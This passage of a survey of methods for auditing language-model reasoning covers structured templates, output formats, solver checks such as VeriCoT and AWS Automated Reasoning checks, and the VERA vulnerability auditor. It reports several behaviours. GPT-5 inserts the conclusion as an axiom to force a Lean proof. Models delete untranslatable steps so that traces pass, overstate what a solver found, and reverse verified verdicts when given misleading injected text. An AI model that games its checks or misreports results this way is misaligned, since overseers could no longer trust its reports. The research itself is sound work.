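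On the formula task, the differences were not statistically significant. The arithmetic audit required exact equality, while the benchmark accepted answers within a tolerance, so many of the audit failures may have been harmless rounding.

A model can write down all the required steps and still carry them out incorrectly. When the researchers prompted the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use the format, fewer than 5% of its rule-based traces failed any given audit, but only 31% of its answers were correct.

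Leng and colleagues also built audits that learn which sequences of steps are usual. The simplest one gives a trace with step names s₁, …, sₙ the probability

P(trace) = P(s₁) × P(s₂) × … × P(sₙ)

where P(s) is roughly how often the name s appears among all steps. More complex versions also consider which names follow one another. None of them needs to know the correct answers. On the rule-based task, the simplest version found that 57% of answers were correct in the most typical third of traces and 32% in the least typical third. On the formula task, one of the complex versions found a gap of the same size, with 97% and 72%. The product shrinks with every added step, so the simplest audit may partly measure the length of the trace.

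Typical reasoning is not necessarily correct, though. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the hand-written audits worked about as well as before on the rule-based task, but the most typical traces were right less often than the least typical ones (33% versus 47% with one version, a difference that could be due to chance). Giving the trained model more attempts at problems with unusual traces also helped little, raising its result from 44.2% with a single attempt to 46.8% at best. The researchers suspect that the model could not solve many of the flagged problems.

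### Templates for reasoning about code

The best evidence that structure can improve answers comes from software. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked models whether two patches, or code changes, would produce the same test results. The models could search the code but not run it. Before writing a conclusion, they had to follow a template that required them to state what each patch changes, trace each test under both patches, and give a counterexample if the results differ. Ugare and Chandra call this semi-formal reasoning because the model still writes in ordinary language.

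In one case, two patches were meant to display a year as two digits, and one of them called format(). Without the template, the model assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it traced the call and found that the project had its own format(), which expects a date and fails when given a number.

The table compares the accuracy of the same models with and without templates. Each task had its own version.

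| Task | Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs of patches | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| 200 AI-written patches, compared with the correct fix | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| The same 200 patches | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Finding all faulty code within five guesses, 90 bugs | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| The same 90 bugs | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |
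| 15 questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| The same 15 questions | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |

The gains on patches are substantial, but those on the other tasks are less certain. On the task of finding faulty code, Opus found four more bugs and Sonnet did not improve.

The result for the difficult patches is also less reassuring than it looks, because the template mainly reduced false alarms and did little to catch real differences. The published percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. On these figures, the template raised the number of equivalent pairs that Opus recognised from 78 to 93, but the number of non-equivalent pairs only from 55 to 58. It also raised the average number of steps from 10 to 28, so part of the gain may come from reading more code. Testing the model without the template but with the same amount of work would help to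 settle this.

Ugare and Chandra scored only the answers in these experiments, because scoring the reasoning would have required expert review. They write that the template prevents models from skipping cases or making unsupported claims, but their error analysis contradicts this. Opus sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, or guessed from its name when the source code was missing. On one question, it carefully traced five functions but overlooked later code that already handled the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer.

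A person can review a completed template more easily than a full log, but a program cannot directly check the template's prose. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) has the model restate its reasoning in a fixed logical vocabulary that analysis tools can check. According to the programme of PLDI (2026), a programming languages conference, the checks caught six of eight wrong judgements in a test of 20 questions about program equivalence.

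### The effect of format on accuracy

Structured records usually use a format such as JSON, which stores text in named fields. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started a debate by reporting that such formats make models reason less accurately, even when the record has only one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Newer experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model and on how much the record requires.

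Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested records of increasing complexity on 100 difficult mathematical problems. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Free prose | One reasoning field | List of steps | Detailed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

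Haiku's sharp drop came mostly from a limit on response length. In a related test, quadrupling the limit raised its score with the detailed record from 52.5% to 84.0%, close to the 88.7% it had scored in prose under the original limit. A higher limit did not help GPT-4o-mini. Sonnet seems unaffected, but when Fan later repeated the test with the detailed record, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's service, which leaves some doubt about the original result.

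Even strong models may lose a little accuracy on problems near their limits. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in prose and 91.0% with the detailed record. This difference of seven problems could be due to chance. With extended thinking on, the gap was 2.3 points.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) used simpler records and found that all six open-weight models they tested lost accuracy on average. Three of the four commercial models, including Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when the prompt merely requested the format. This fits Fan's finding that Haiku performs well with a light record.

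Developers can also enforce a format with software that blocks any word that would break it. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss in open models to requesting the format, which lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, while enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement mattered more, lowering Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.2 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3.

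Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement should not reduce accuracy if the reasoning is already written and the format permits the correct answer. Let P(y) be the probability that the model would give the correct answer y in the right format without enforcement. With enforcement, the probability becomes

P′(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted words at position t of the answer. No Zₜ can exceed 1, so P′(y) is never lower than P(y). If P(y) is 0.6 and the product is 0.8, for example, the probability rises to 0.75. In tests on open models, enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. The proof does not cover rules imposed on the reasoning itself, which can help or harm depending on which lines of reasoning they exclude.

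Enforcing a format can also produce records that are complete but useless. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another format with named fields, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematical problems fell by 59 points. In one answer field, the model wrote "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," which would pass a check that looked only for empty fields.

Letting the model also write free text seems to avoid most of the loss in accuracy. In *Prove What You Can*, every goal, derivation and verdict begins with a field for unrestricted reasoning. With recent models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3, accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary written reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

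### Filling in the fields after choosing an answer

A model may choose an answer first and then fill in the fields to support it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another experiment that cut traces short, found that the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the reasoning in only 32% of cases. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. They could also change the answer by altering that activity, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one. Both studies used free prose, but a required field would not obviously prevent the same behaviour.

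Placing the reasoning before the answer can help, although other instructions may undo this. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a short prompt containing a four-part reasoning template, the model correctly chose driving in all 100 runs of a follow-up test. Jo then put the template in a much longer prompt that also told the model to make its point first. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one version of that prompt and in six of 20 with another. In one run, it recommended walking and then completed the template correctly, noting that the car had to be at the car wash. This is only one question, but it shows that a model can complete the template correctly and still give a wrong answer, an error that comparing the two would reveal.

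When a model works as an agent, its log can show the order of its steps. *SWE-Proof* (2026) studies agents that must submit both a software fix and a machine-checked proof. A proof that passes before the agent edits the code may have guided the fix, while one written afterwards only certifies a fix the agent had already chosen.

The most reliable way to protect accuracy makes this problem worse. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely in one call and put the result into the required format in a second. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with doing both at once, and reduced it in two. However, the record is then a summary written after the model has reached its answer, and it may leave out doubts or fill gaps in the original reasoning. Reviewers who want to know how the model arrived at its answer should therefore keep the first response as well. They need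 only the record and the chart to check whether the chart gives a weight of 60 kg.

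## Translating reasoning into logic and checking it with a solver

A short program can check the sums in a structured record, but many conclusions depend on rules that interact. For example, a passenger's right to an airline refund may depend on a general rule, two exceptions and a date. A solver can decide such questions once the rules and the reasoning are translated into logical formulas. Language models now do most of this translation, which is the weakest part of these systems.

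### What a solver decides

Let K be the formulas accepted so far and F the next step. The solver tests whether K and F can both be true, and whether K and the negation of F can both be true. If K and the negation of F cannot both be true, K entails F, so F is true whenever K is. If K and F cannot both be true, K contradicts F. If both combinations are possible, K neither entails nor contradicts F.

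In the dosing example, suppose that in K the weight is 60 kg and the daily dose in milligrams is 15 times the weight.

| Step F | K and F together | K and not-F together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daily dose is 900 mg | Possible | Impossible | K entails F |
| The daily dose is 960 mg | Impossible | Possible | K contradicts F |
| The patient has kidney disease | Possible | Possible | K leaves F open |

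The third statement may well be true, but nothing in K settles it.

A faulty K can also make the solver approve any conclusion. If K gives the weight as both 60 kg and 66 kg, K cannot be true, so K and not-F cannot both be true, whatever F is. By the definition above, K then entails every statement, including that the dose is 5,000 mg. A checker therefore has to test K for contradictions before relying on an entailment.

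### VeriCoT

VeriCoT, which Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VERICOT*, applies these tests to a reasoning trace in ordinary language. It works through the steps in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. It reuses existing terms where it can, such as a function for a person's birth year, and adds new ones where it must. If repeated attempts fail, the step counts as untranslatable.
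2. Z3, a widely used solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic, tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the step.
3. If they do not, Z3 tests whether they entail it. If they do, VeriCoT accepts the step.
4. If the step is still open, a language model proposes missing premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, drops any that contradict the accepted formulas and tests for entailment again. If the step still does not follow, it counts as ungrounded.
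5. As an option, a judge model assesses the added premises. It checks whether the document supports those taken from it and whether the common-sense ones are acceptable.

A trace passes only if every step does.

In the paper's main example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The document states that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

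| Step in the trace | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Origin of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
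| Charlie qualifies | None needed | |

The second step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the third because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. For the first step, the solver confirms only that a statement implies itself. It doesn't check whether the question contains that statement, which is left to the model that proposed the premise and the judge that assessed it.

According to the paper, the second step would contradict the added premise if the step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15". This is a mistake, because the premise only limits his age to at most 18, and an age of 14 satisfies both limits. The false step would only be unsupported, so VeriCoT should label it ungrounded. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as a premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. The trace fails either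 way, but a contradiction means that the step or one of the premises is false, while an ungrounded step may be false or may just lack a premise that nobody supplied.

Something similar happened in one of the test cases, a puzzle about animals. The trace contained the claim that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal in the puzzle eats another. VeriCoT labelled this claim ungrounded. The claim is actually false, because the puzzle includes the fact that the rabbit eats the dog, but this fact was not among the formulas given to the solver.

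### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter uses artificial facts and rules like those in the animal puzzle, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about US tax law. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | Pass rate | Correct answers among passed traces | Correct answers among all traces | Correct answers among failed traces |
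|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

A pass is strong evidence of a correct answer on ProofWriter but adds very little on biomedical questions. About 86 of the 340 biomedical traces passed, and 72 or 73 of those had correct answers. Picking 86 traces at random would have given about 70 correct answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A hospital that used only passed traces would set aside three quarters of the model's work to gain at most a few percentage points in accuracy. The seven-point gain on tax law is based on about 56 passed traces and could also be due to chance.

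The datasets probably differ because ProofWriter states nearly everything its answers require, in sentences already close to logic. Biomedical reasoning depends on background knowledge, which VeriCoT has to add as premises. Without added premises, few traces passed (3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA). But premises can be wrong. On BioASQ, a judge model rated 87.3% of the premises attributed to the source as supported by it. If a trace needed five such premises and errors were independent, all five would be supported about half the time (0.873⁵ = 0.51).

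One biomedical trace concerned whether certain channels in cell membranes could deliver drugs. It included the claim that the channels pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and later the claim that they pass large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT reported a contradiction, but only after a model had added the common-sense premise that all such therapeutic molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. A reviewer would need to check that premise before accepting the result.

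These figures compare passes with final answers, although VeriCoT is meant to check the reasoning. The trace about the mouse reached the right answer but should still fail. A good check can therefore fail many traces with correct answers, and the table cannot show how many faulty steps VeriCoT catches.

### Revising a trace until it passes

When a trace fails, VeriCoT can return its findings to the model and ask for a revision. With feedback from the solver alone, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ, and from 15.2% to 25.2% on tax law. Adding the judge's assessment of the premises made little consistent difference.

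Revision hardly improved the answers. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on tax law. On ProofWriter, about 78% of the traces that passed only after revision had correct answers, compared with 94% of those that passed at the first attempt. The other two datasets each had fewer than 40 newly passed traces, too few for a useful comparison. A system that allows revisions should record which traces needed them.

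A model can also make a trace pass by removing a step that cannot be translated into logic. In a tax case, the model wrote that there might be jurisdictional implications. VeriCoT could not translate this step because its formulas cannot express possibility. The model deleted the step, and the trace passed. The researchers considered the step unnecessary for that question, but a similar revision could remove a doubt that a lawyer would want to see.

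Other systems check each step before the model writes the next. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to test each new step and a judge to assess its premises. If the step scores too low, the model goes back and rewrites it. Average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 70.7% to 78.5% for GPT-4o-mini, but accuracy did not always improve when more steps passed verification. On one logic dataset, the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that failed verification fell from 76% to 28%, while accuracy went from 79.3% to 77.6%.

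*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test. A model solves logic puzzles one claim at a time, such as that Alice owns the cat, and a program rejects any claim that contradicts those already accepted. The program does not require the clues to entail the claim, so it would accept a statement like "at most 15" if nothing ruled it out. On 14 puzzles, Claude Haiku solved none with ordinary written reasoning, 12 with the check, and all 14 when the program also pointed it to the item with the fewest remaining options. In a separate comparison, these hints alone led to a correct solution every time, and the check alone did so in 72% of cases. As with SAFE's corrections, guidance helped more than detecting errors.

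### A fixed rulebook

VeriCoT needs new premises for every trace. A company that applies the same rules thousands of times can translate them into logic once and have its experts review the result. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a service for this purpose called Automated Reasoning checks. It tests a chatbot's statements against a formal rulebook, so it can find a wrong conclusion without access to the reasoning trace.

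An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the service builds the rulebook:

1. It splits the policy document into passages, and a language model translates each into variables and rules. If a formula has an error in its syntax, the model receives the error and tries again.
2. The service combines the passages, merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and removes duplicate rules.
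3. Programs look for unused variables and contradictory rules, and a solver generates test cases.
4. Experts can review the rules in structured English, test them with their own questions and correct them. This stage is optional.

For example, the AWS documentation in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* has a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service may take parental leave:

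isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that they work full-time and have been at the company for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible for parental leave. A language model translates the employee's message into the premises isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the reply into the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The solver finds that the rulebook and the premises entail the claim, so the service returns "valid". It would return "invalid" if they contradicted the claim, and "satisfiable" if they neither entailed nor contradicted it. "Impossible" means that the premises contradict the rulebook. Other labels mark text that the service could not translate reliably.

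A solver can find combinations of rules that a language model overlooks. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies. Without credits, a senior pays (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but using them cuts the discount to 25%. Admission is then 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The visitor covers $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of (9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34. Whether a senior with $35.40 can afford admission therefore depends on whether they use credits, so the service returned "satisfiable" for the answer that $35.40 is not enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged that answer valid.

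### Why the service compares several translations

If the translation turns "two years" into 2 months instead of 24, the solver's result will be wrong even though its deduction is valid. AWS advises customers to describe each variable in detail, including its unit and other phrases people might use for it.

The service also has three language models translate each statement independently. A solver then tests whether the translations are equivalent. By default, all three must agree before the service accepts a translation. Like majority voting, this check misses errors that all the models share.

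An and colleagues tested the service three times on each of 563 statements about policy documents. No human had reviewed the rulebooks. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 were on valid statements and 558 were on statements that were not valid, for instance because a necessary condition was missing. The comparison included judge models that read the document directly.

| Check | Valid statements confirmed | Other statements wrongly approved | Soundness | Precision for approved statements |
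|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Service, three matching translations | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Judge model, three matching verdicts | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| One judge model with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

Requiring three matching translations reduced wrong approvals by almost two thirds, but also nearly halved the number of valid statements confirmed.

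### What "over 99% soundness" measures

Soundness here has a particular definition:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

Soundness is 99.4%, with 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. The measure counts every refusal to approve as harmless, so a check that never approved anything would score 100%. The score also depends on the share of statements that are invalid. The single judge in the table approved 8.8% of the invalid statements, but if only a tenth of all statements were invalid, its soundness would still be 99.1%.

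A user who receives an approved answer needs to know how often approved statements are correct. Ten of the 179 were wrong, a precision of 94.4%. This is only slightly better than the judge models' precision, and with so few errors the difference could be due to chance. A solver's verdict still has an advantage over a judge model's opinion, because it identifies the rules behind the decision and another program can confirm the logic.

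The service failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 valid statements (85%). An and colleagues defend this trade-off for regulated industries, where a wrong approval can cause harm and an unconfirmed answer can be passed to staff. That is reasonable if staff have time, but in this test they would have had to handle 89% of all answers.

In the benchmark, the strictest setting detected 14.9% of correct responses, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. By contrast, AWS's marketing post *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and Amazon's Byron Cook gave a similar figure in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026).

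In a case study of an airline's refund policy, human review of the rulebook raised the share of valid statements confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. For example, the first translation had not connected the general rule that passengers who do not travel on a flight that operated get no refund with the exception, elsewhere in the policy, for passengers denied boarding. Fixing the rulebook took several hours. The test had only 62 statements, and the reviewers had already used about two thirds of them while making corrections, so it is weak evidence about how the service would perform on new questions.

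The service can also return its findings to a chatbot for revision. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service judged valid from 9% to 46%, but it was grading answers revised with its own feedback. On the benchmark, the service approved 23.6% of answers after ten rounds. Soundness was 89.9% when graded by a panel of judge models, which means the panel rejected about two in five of the approved answers, although the panel can also make mistakes.

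### Facts that have no variable

A rulebook can only cover facts it has variables for. The AWS documentation gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rulebook has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may return "valid", because the student's conclusion follows from the translated facts, which omit the word "fake". A structured record without a field for kidney function has the same weakness.

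According to the documentation, the service will probably list the fake note among the parts of the text that it could not translate, but an application that reads only the word "valid" would miss this warning. The service does not block anything itself, as AWS explains in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, so the customer's software has to handle each finding. A cautious customer would treat an approval with untranslated text as unconfirmed.

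### When the formulas do not match the text

A model that writes both the formulas and the proof could make its task easier by changing the problem. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, call this formalization gaming. They use the term for a wrong translation that makes a proof possible when a correct translation would not, whether or not the model intended it.

One study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems written in English. For each problem, the models had to translate the premises into axioms, which are statements assumed without proof, and then prove or refute the conclusion in Lean. Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, but it cannot check whether the axioms match the English text.

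Kim and colleagues found little gaming when the models wrote the translation and the proof in a single pass. In some runs they told the model which answer to prove, and in others they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. A judge model examined 124 wrong answers that came with an accepted proof and found the translation correct in 95 of them. The hint seemed to have some effect, since 35% of the wrong answers in runs with the hint had faulty translations, compared with 16% in runs without it.

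In a second version, the model first wrote the axioms and the statement to prove. It then received them again with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added invented axioms in 107 of 909 runs. The researchers excluded two of these because the source problems were faulty. In 59 of the remaining 105, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom. This tended to happen after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. The design may have encouraged it, because the model could not go back and repair a poor translation. A program can detect such additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof.

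DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms at the second stage. Its errors came earlier, in the translation, where there was no earlier version to compare against. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs another rule connecting Tokyo with that event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning trace included a remark that this reading would make the proof trivial. Lean accepted the proof, the answer matched the answer key, and the judge model missed the error.

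GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly but could not prove the conclusion. It added the conclusion as an axiom, then rejected this as illegitimate and answered "uncertain", which the answer key counts as wrong. Grading by the final answer would therefore have scored the mistranslation above the correct translation. Some mistranslations escape detection, so the low rate of gaming found in single-pass generation is also a minimum.

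These results apply differently to Amazon's system and VeriCoT. Amazon's fixed rulebook prevents a model from inventing rules while it checks an answer, but the model can still misread the answer. VeriCoT deliberately has a model add premises so that a step follows. This helps expose hidden assumptions, but the solver doesn't check whether they are true. Someone still has to check the premises or trust the judge model to do so.

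### Assumptions that lawyers leave unstated

Even a careful translator sometimes cannot tell whether an assumption is acceptable. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied statements about real confidentiality agreements. The original labels recorded whether a contract supported or contradicted each statement. The researchers relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, and 89 (22%) changed from supported or contradicted to neutral.

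One clause, for instance, allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. If the agreement states that purpose, it follows that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, but the clause alone does not establish that the agreement states it. The two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a contract fully supported a statement.

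The researchers then had five language models translate the clauses into logic. Some translations contained axioms with no basis in the contract, such as obligations that continue after it ends. The researchers also asked the models to work out the solver's result from the same formulas, then compared their answers with the solver's verdicts. The models often reported that a contract supported or contradicted a statement when the solver found it neutral. The researchers call this "scope laundering", and its rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss-120b to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid formulas reduces Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

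The models' own verdicts nevertheless matched the strict labels more often than the solver's did. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy was 65.3% without the solver and 60.3% with it. Most of this gap comes from formulas that could not run, and excluding them would raise the solver's accuracy to about 64%. The paper also reports 83.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the solver and 74.5% with it, but its breakdown of Claude's solver errors adds up to only 12%, so this comparison is unreliable. An auditor should still keep the solver's output, because a correct guess about the result does not provide the evidence that running the solver would.

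Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change a neutral verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the example above, the lawyer would only have to confirm that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. This seems better than having a model guess, but the researchers have not yet tested it.

### Reporting the solver's verdict

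Even when the translation and the verdict are both correct, the answer can be wrong if a language model writes the final message. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested this last stage on its own. They gave five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters simple logic problems, along with verdicts that a separate check had confirmed. The models only had to report the results.

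Under normal conditions, they reversed just 4 of 240 verdicts. When the material also contained text meant to mislead them, they reversed 61%. Instructions to distrust such text lowered the rate to 14%, but misleading text written with those instructions in mind raised it to as much as 43%. The study did not include larger commercial models, which may be more resistant.

In 57% of the reversals without protective instructions, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then gave the user the opposite conclusion. A monitor that compared only the quoted verdict with the solver's output would have missed these cases. A security team could therefore receive a report that correctly quotes the solver's result and still calls an unsafe function safe.

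Huang and Deng recommend having an ordinary program report the conclusion instead of the model. If the solver's result settles a yes-or-no question, the program can print the answer directly, and the model can add an explanation underneath. This removes errors in reporting the result, but the answer will still be wrong if the formulas misstate the question.

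## Auditing explanations of software vulnerabilities

Fixed checks suit source code better than contracts or medical notes, because a program can read code without a language model translating it first. Many memory errors also follow rules that are simple enough to write down. Hu and colleagues use both advantages in the Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor (VERA). A model that looks for vulnerabilities writes its reasoning into a structured record, and VERA compares the record with the code.

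### A bug as a sequence of memory states

A C program requests a block of memory and frees it after use. A pointer is a variable that holds the block's address, and it still holds that address after the program frees the block. If the program then uses the pointer, it has a use-after-free bug. The memory may contain other data by then, so the bug can corrupt data, crash the program or let an attacker run code, according to *CWE-416*, the entry for this bug in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses.

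Hu and colleagues give each block of memory one of three states: null, allocated or freed. Pointers that hold the same address are called aliases and always share a state. Three types of bug then have short definitions:

- Use-after-free: the program uses memory in the freed state.
- Double free: the program frees memory that is already in the freed state.
- Memory leak: the program loses its last pointer to memory that is still allocated.

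Their main example is a function that removes an entry from a cache.

| Step | What the code does | State of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the entry and stops if there is none | Allocated |
| 2 | Calls `cache_remove`, which deletes the key from the index | Allocated |
| 3 | Lowers the entry's reference count and continues if it reaches zero | Allocated |
| 4 | Frees the entry's name, then the entry itself | Freed |
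| 5 | Passes the entry's name to a logging function | Freed, so this is the bug |

An outdated comment beside step 2 describes the call as removing the entry itself. A model analysed the function and correctly reported a use-after-free, but it relied on the comment. According to its explanation, `cache_remove` frees the entry and the bug is in step 3, where the program reads the reference count. A judge model made the same mistake and accepted the explanation. A developer who trusted the explanation might move the `cache_remove` call to the end of the function, but the real bug, in step 5, would remain.

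### The record and its eight checks

VERA has the model fill in four blocks:

1. **Scope:** the pointers, their starting states and aliases, and every operation that allocates, frees or uses memory.
2. **Trace:** the possible paths through the code, and the state of the memory after each operation.
3. **Weaknesses:** for each type of bug, whether the trace contains it.
4. **Conclusion:** vulnerable or safe, with the rule that the code breaks.

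For the cache function, the model's first block lists the lookup, the call to `cache_remove` and the use of the reference count. It omits the real frees in step 4 and the logging call in step 5. The second block records `cache_remove` as changing the entry from allocated to freed. The last two blocks report a use-after-free.

VERA then runs eight stages, each aimed at one type of error.

| Stage | Error it looks for | Checked by |
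|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | A missing or invented variable or operation, or a wrong starting state | Program |
| 2. Assumptions | A claim about other code or project habits that the source does not support | Judge model |
| 3. Paths | A step in the trace on a path that the record never declared | Program |
| 4. Dead code | Evidence from code that can never run | Program |
| 5. Trace coverage | An operation that the first block lists but the trace skips | Program |
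| 6. State transitions | A change of state that does not fit the operation or the order of the code | Program |
| 7. Aliases | A missing or invented alias, or aliases with different states | Judge model |
| 8. Verdict | A conclusion that conflicts with the trace or the list of weaknesses | Program, with a judge model for the written rationale |

Three stages expose the mistake about the cache. Stage 1 reports the missing operations, stage 2 reports the unsupported assumption about `cache_remove`, and stage 6 reports the change to the freed state. Stage 8 reports nothing because the verdict follows from the trace, even though the trace is false.

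VERA reads code excerpts and does not compile the project. It classes a record with any clear failure as having major errors, but gives only a warning when there is too little code to tell whether the record fails, for example when the excerpt calls a function whose code is not included.

Finding a cited operation in the code does not show that the explanation cites the right one. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) had a model generate the line it considered vulnerable, then used a program to replace that line with the most similar one in the source. Every citation then pointed to real code, but about 16% pointed to the wrong line. Human raters also found many unsupported claims in a small model's explanations of 50 vulnerable functions, even though the model had been given the correct line and type of weakness for each.

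### An expert audit of ordinary explanations

To see how often explanations go wrong without a record, Hu and colleagues had two security experts read free-prose explanations from four models. The test used 64 use-after-free bugs, each in a vulnerable and a patched version. The third column below can be calculated from the first two because the test had equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions.

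| Model | Correct verdicts | Patched functions flagged | Vulnerable functions flagged | Vulnerable functions with the right bug type | Responses with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 49% | 69% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 56% | 13% | 28% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59% | 46% | 64% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 74% | 66% | 3% | 22% |

The models flagged more than half of the vulnerable functions but rarely named a use-after-free. Even GPT-5.5 gave the right type of bug in fewer than a quarter of its correct alarms. Some of the other explanations may describe a related flaw, since one bug can cause another, but most would not point a developer directly to the problem.

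The paper's abstract states that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The table contains no such figure. The closest is 61%, the share of Sonnet 5's statements about outside knowledge that were false. Only 44% of Sonnet 5's responses contained such statements, and the other models made hardly any. The text also states that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest value in the table is 58%.

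One of the examples is debatable too. Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of a Linux function and cited a known vulnerability. Hu and colleagues count the citation as false because that vulnerability is a reference-counting defect rather than a use-after-free. But MITRE lists incorrect reference counts among the causes of use-after-free bugs, so the citation may have been relevant to the vulnerable version.

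A second example shows more clearly why assumptions need their own field. Sonnet 5 declared another function safe on the grounds that the Linux kernel, by convention, always passes it a valid pointer. Nothing in the excerpt supported this. An analyst could easily miss such an assumption in a paragraph of prose.

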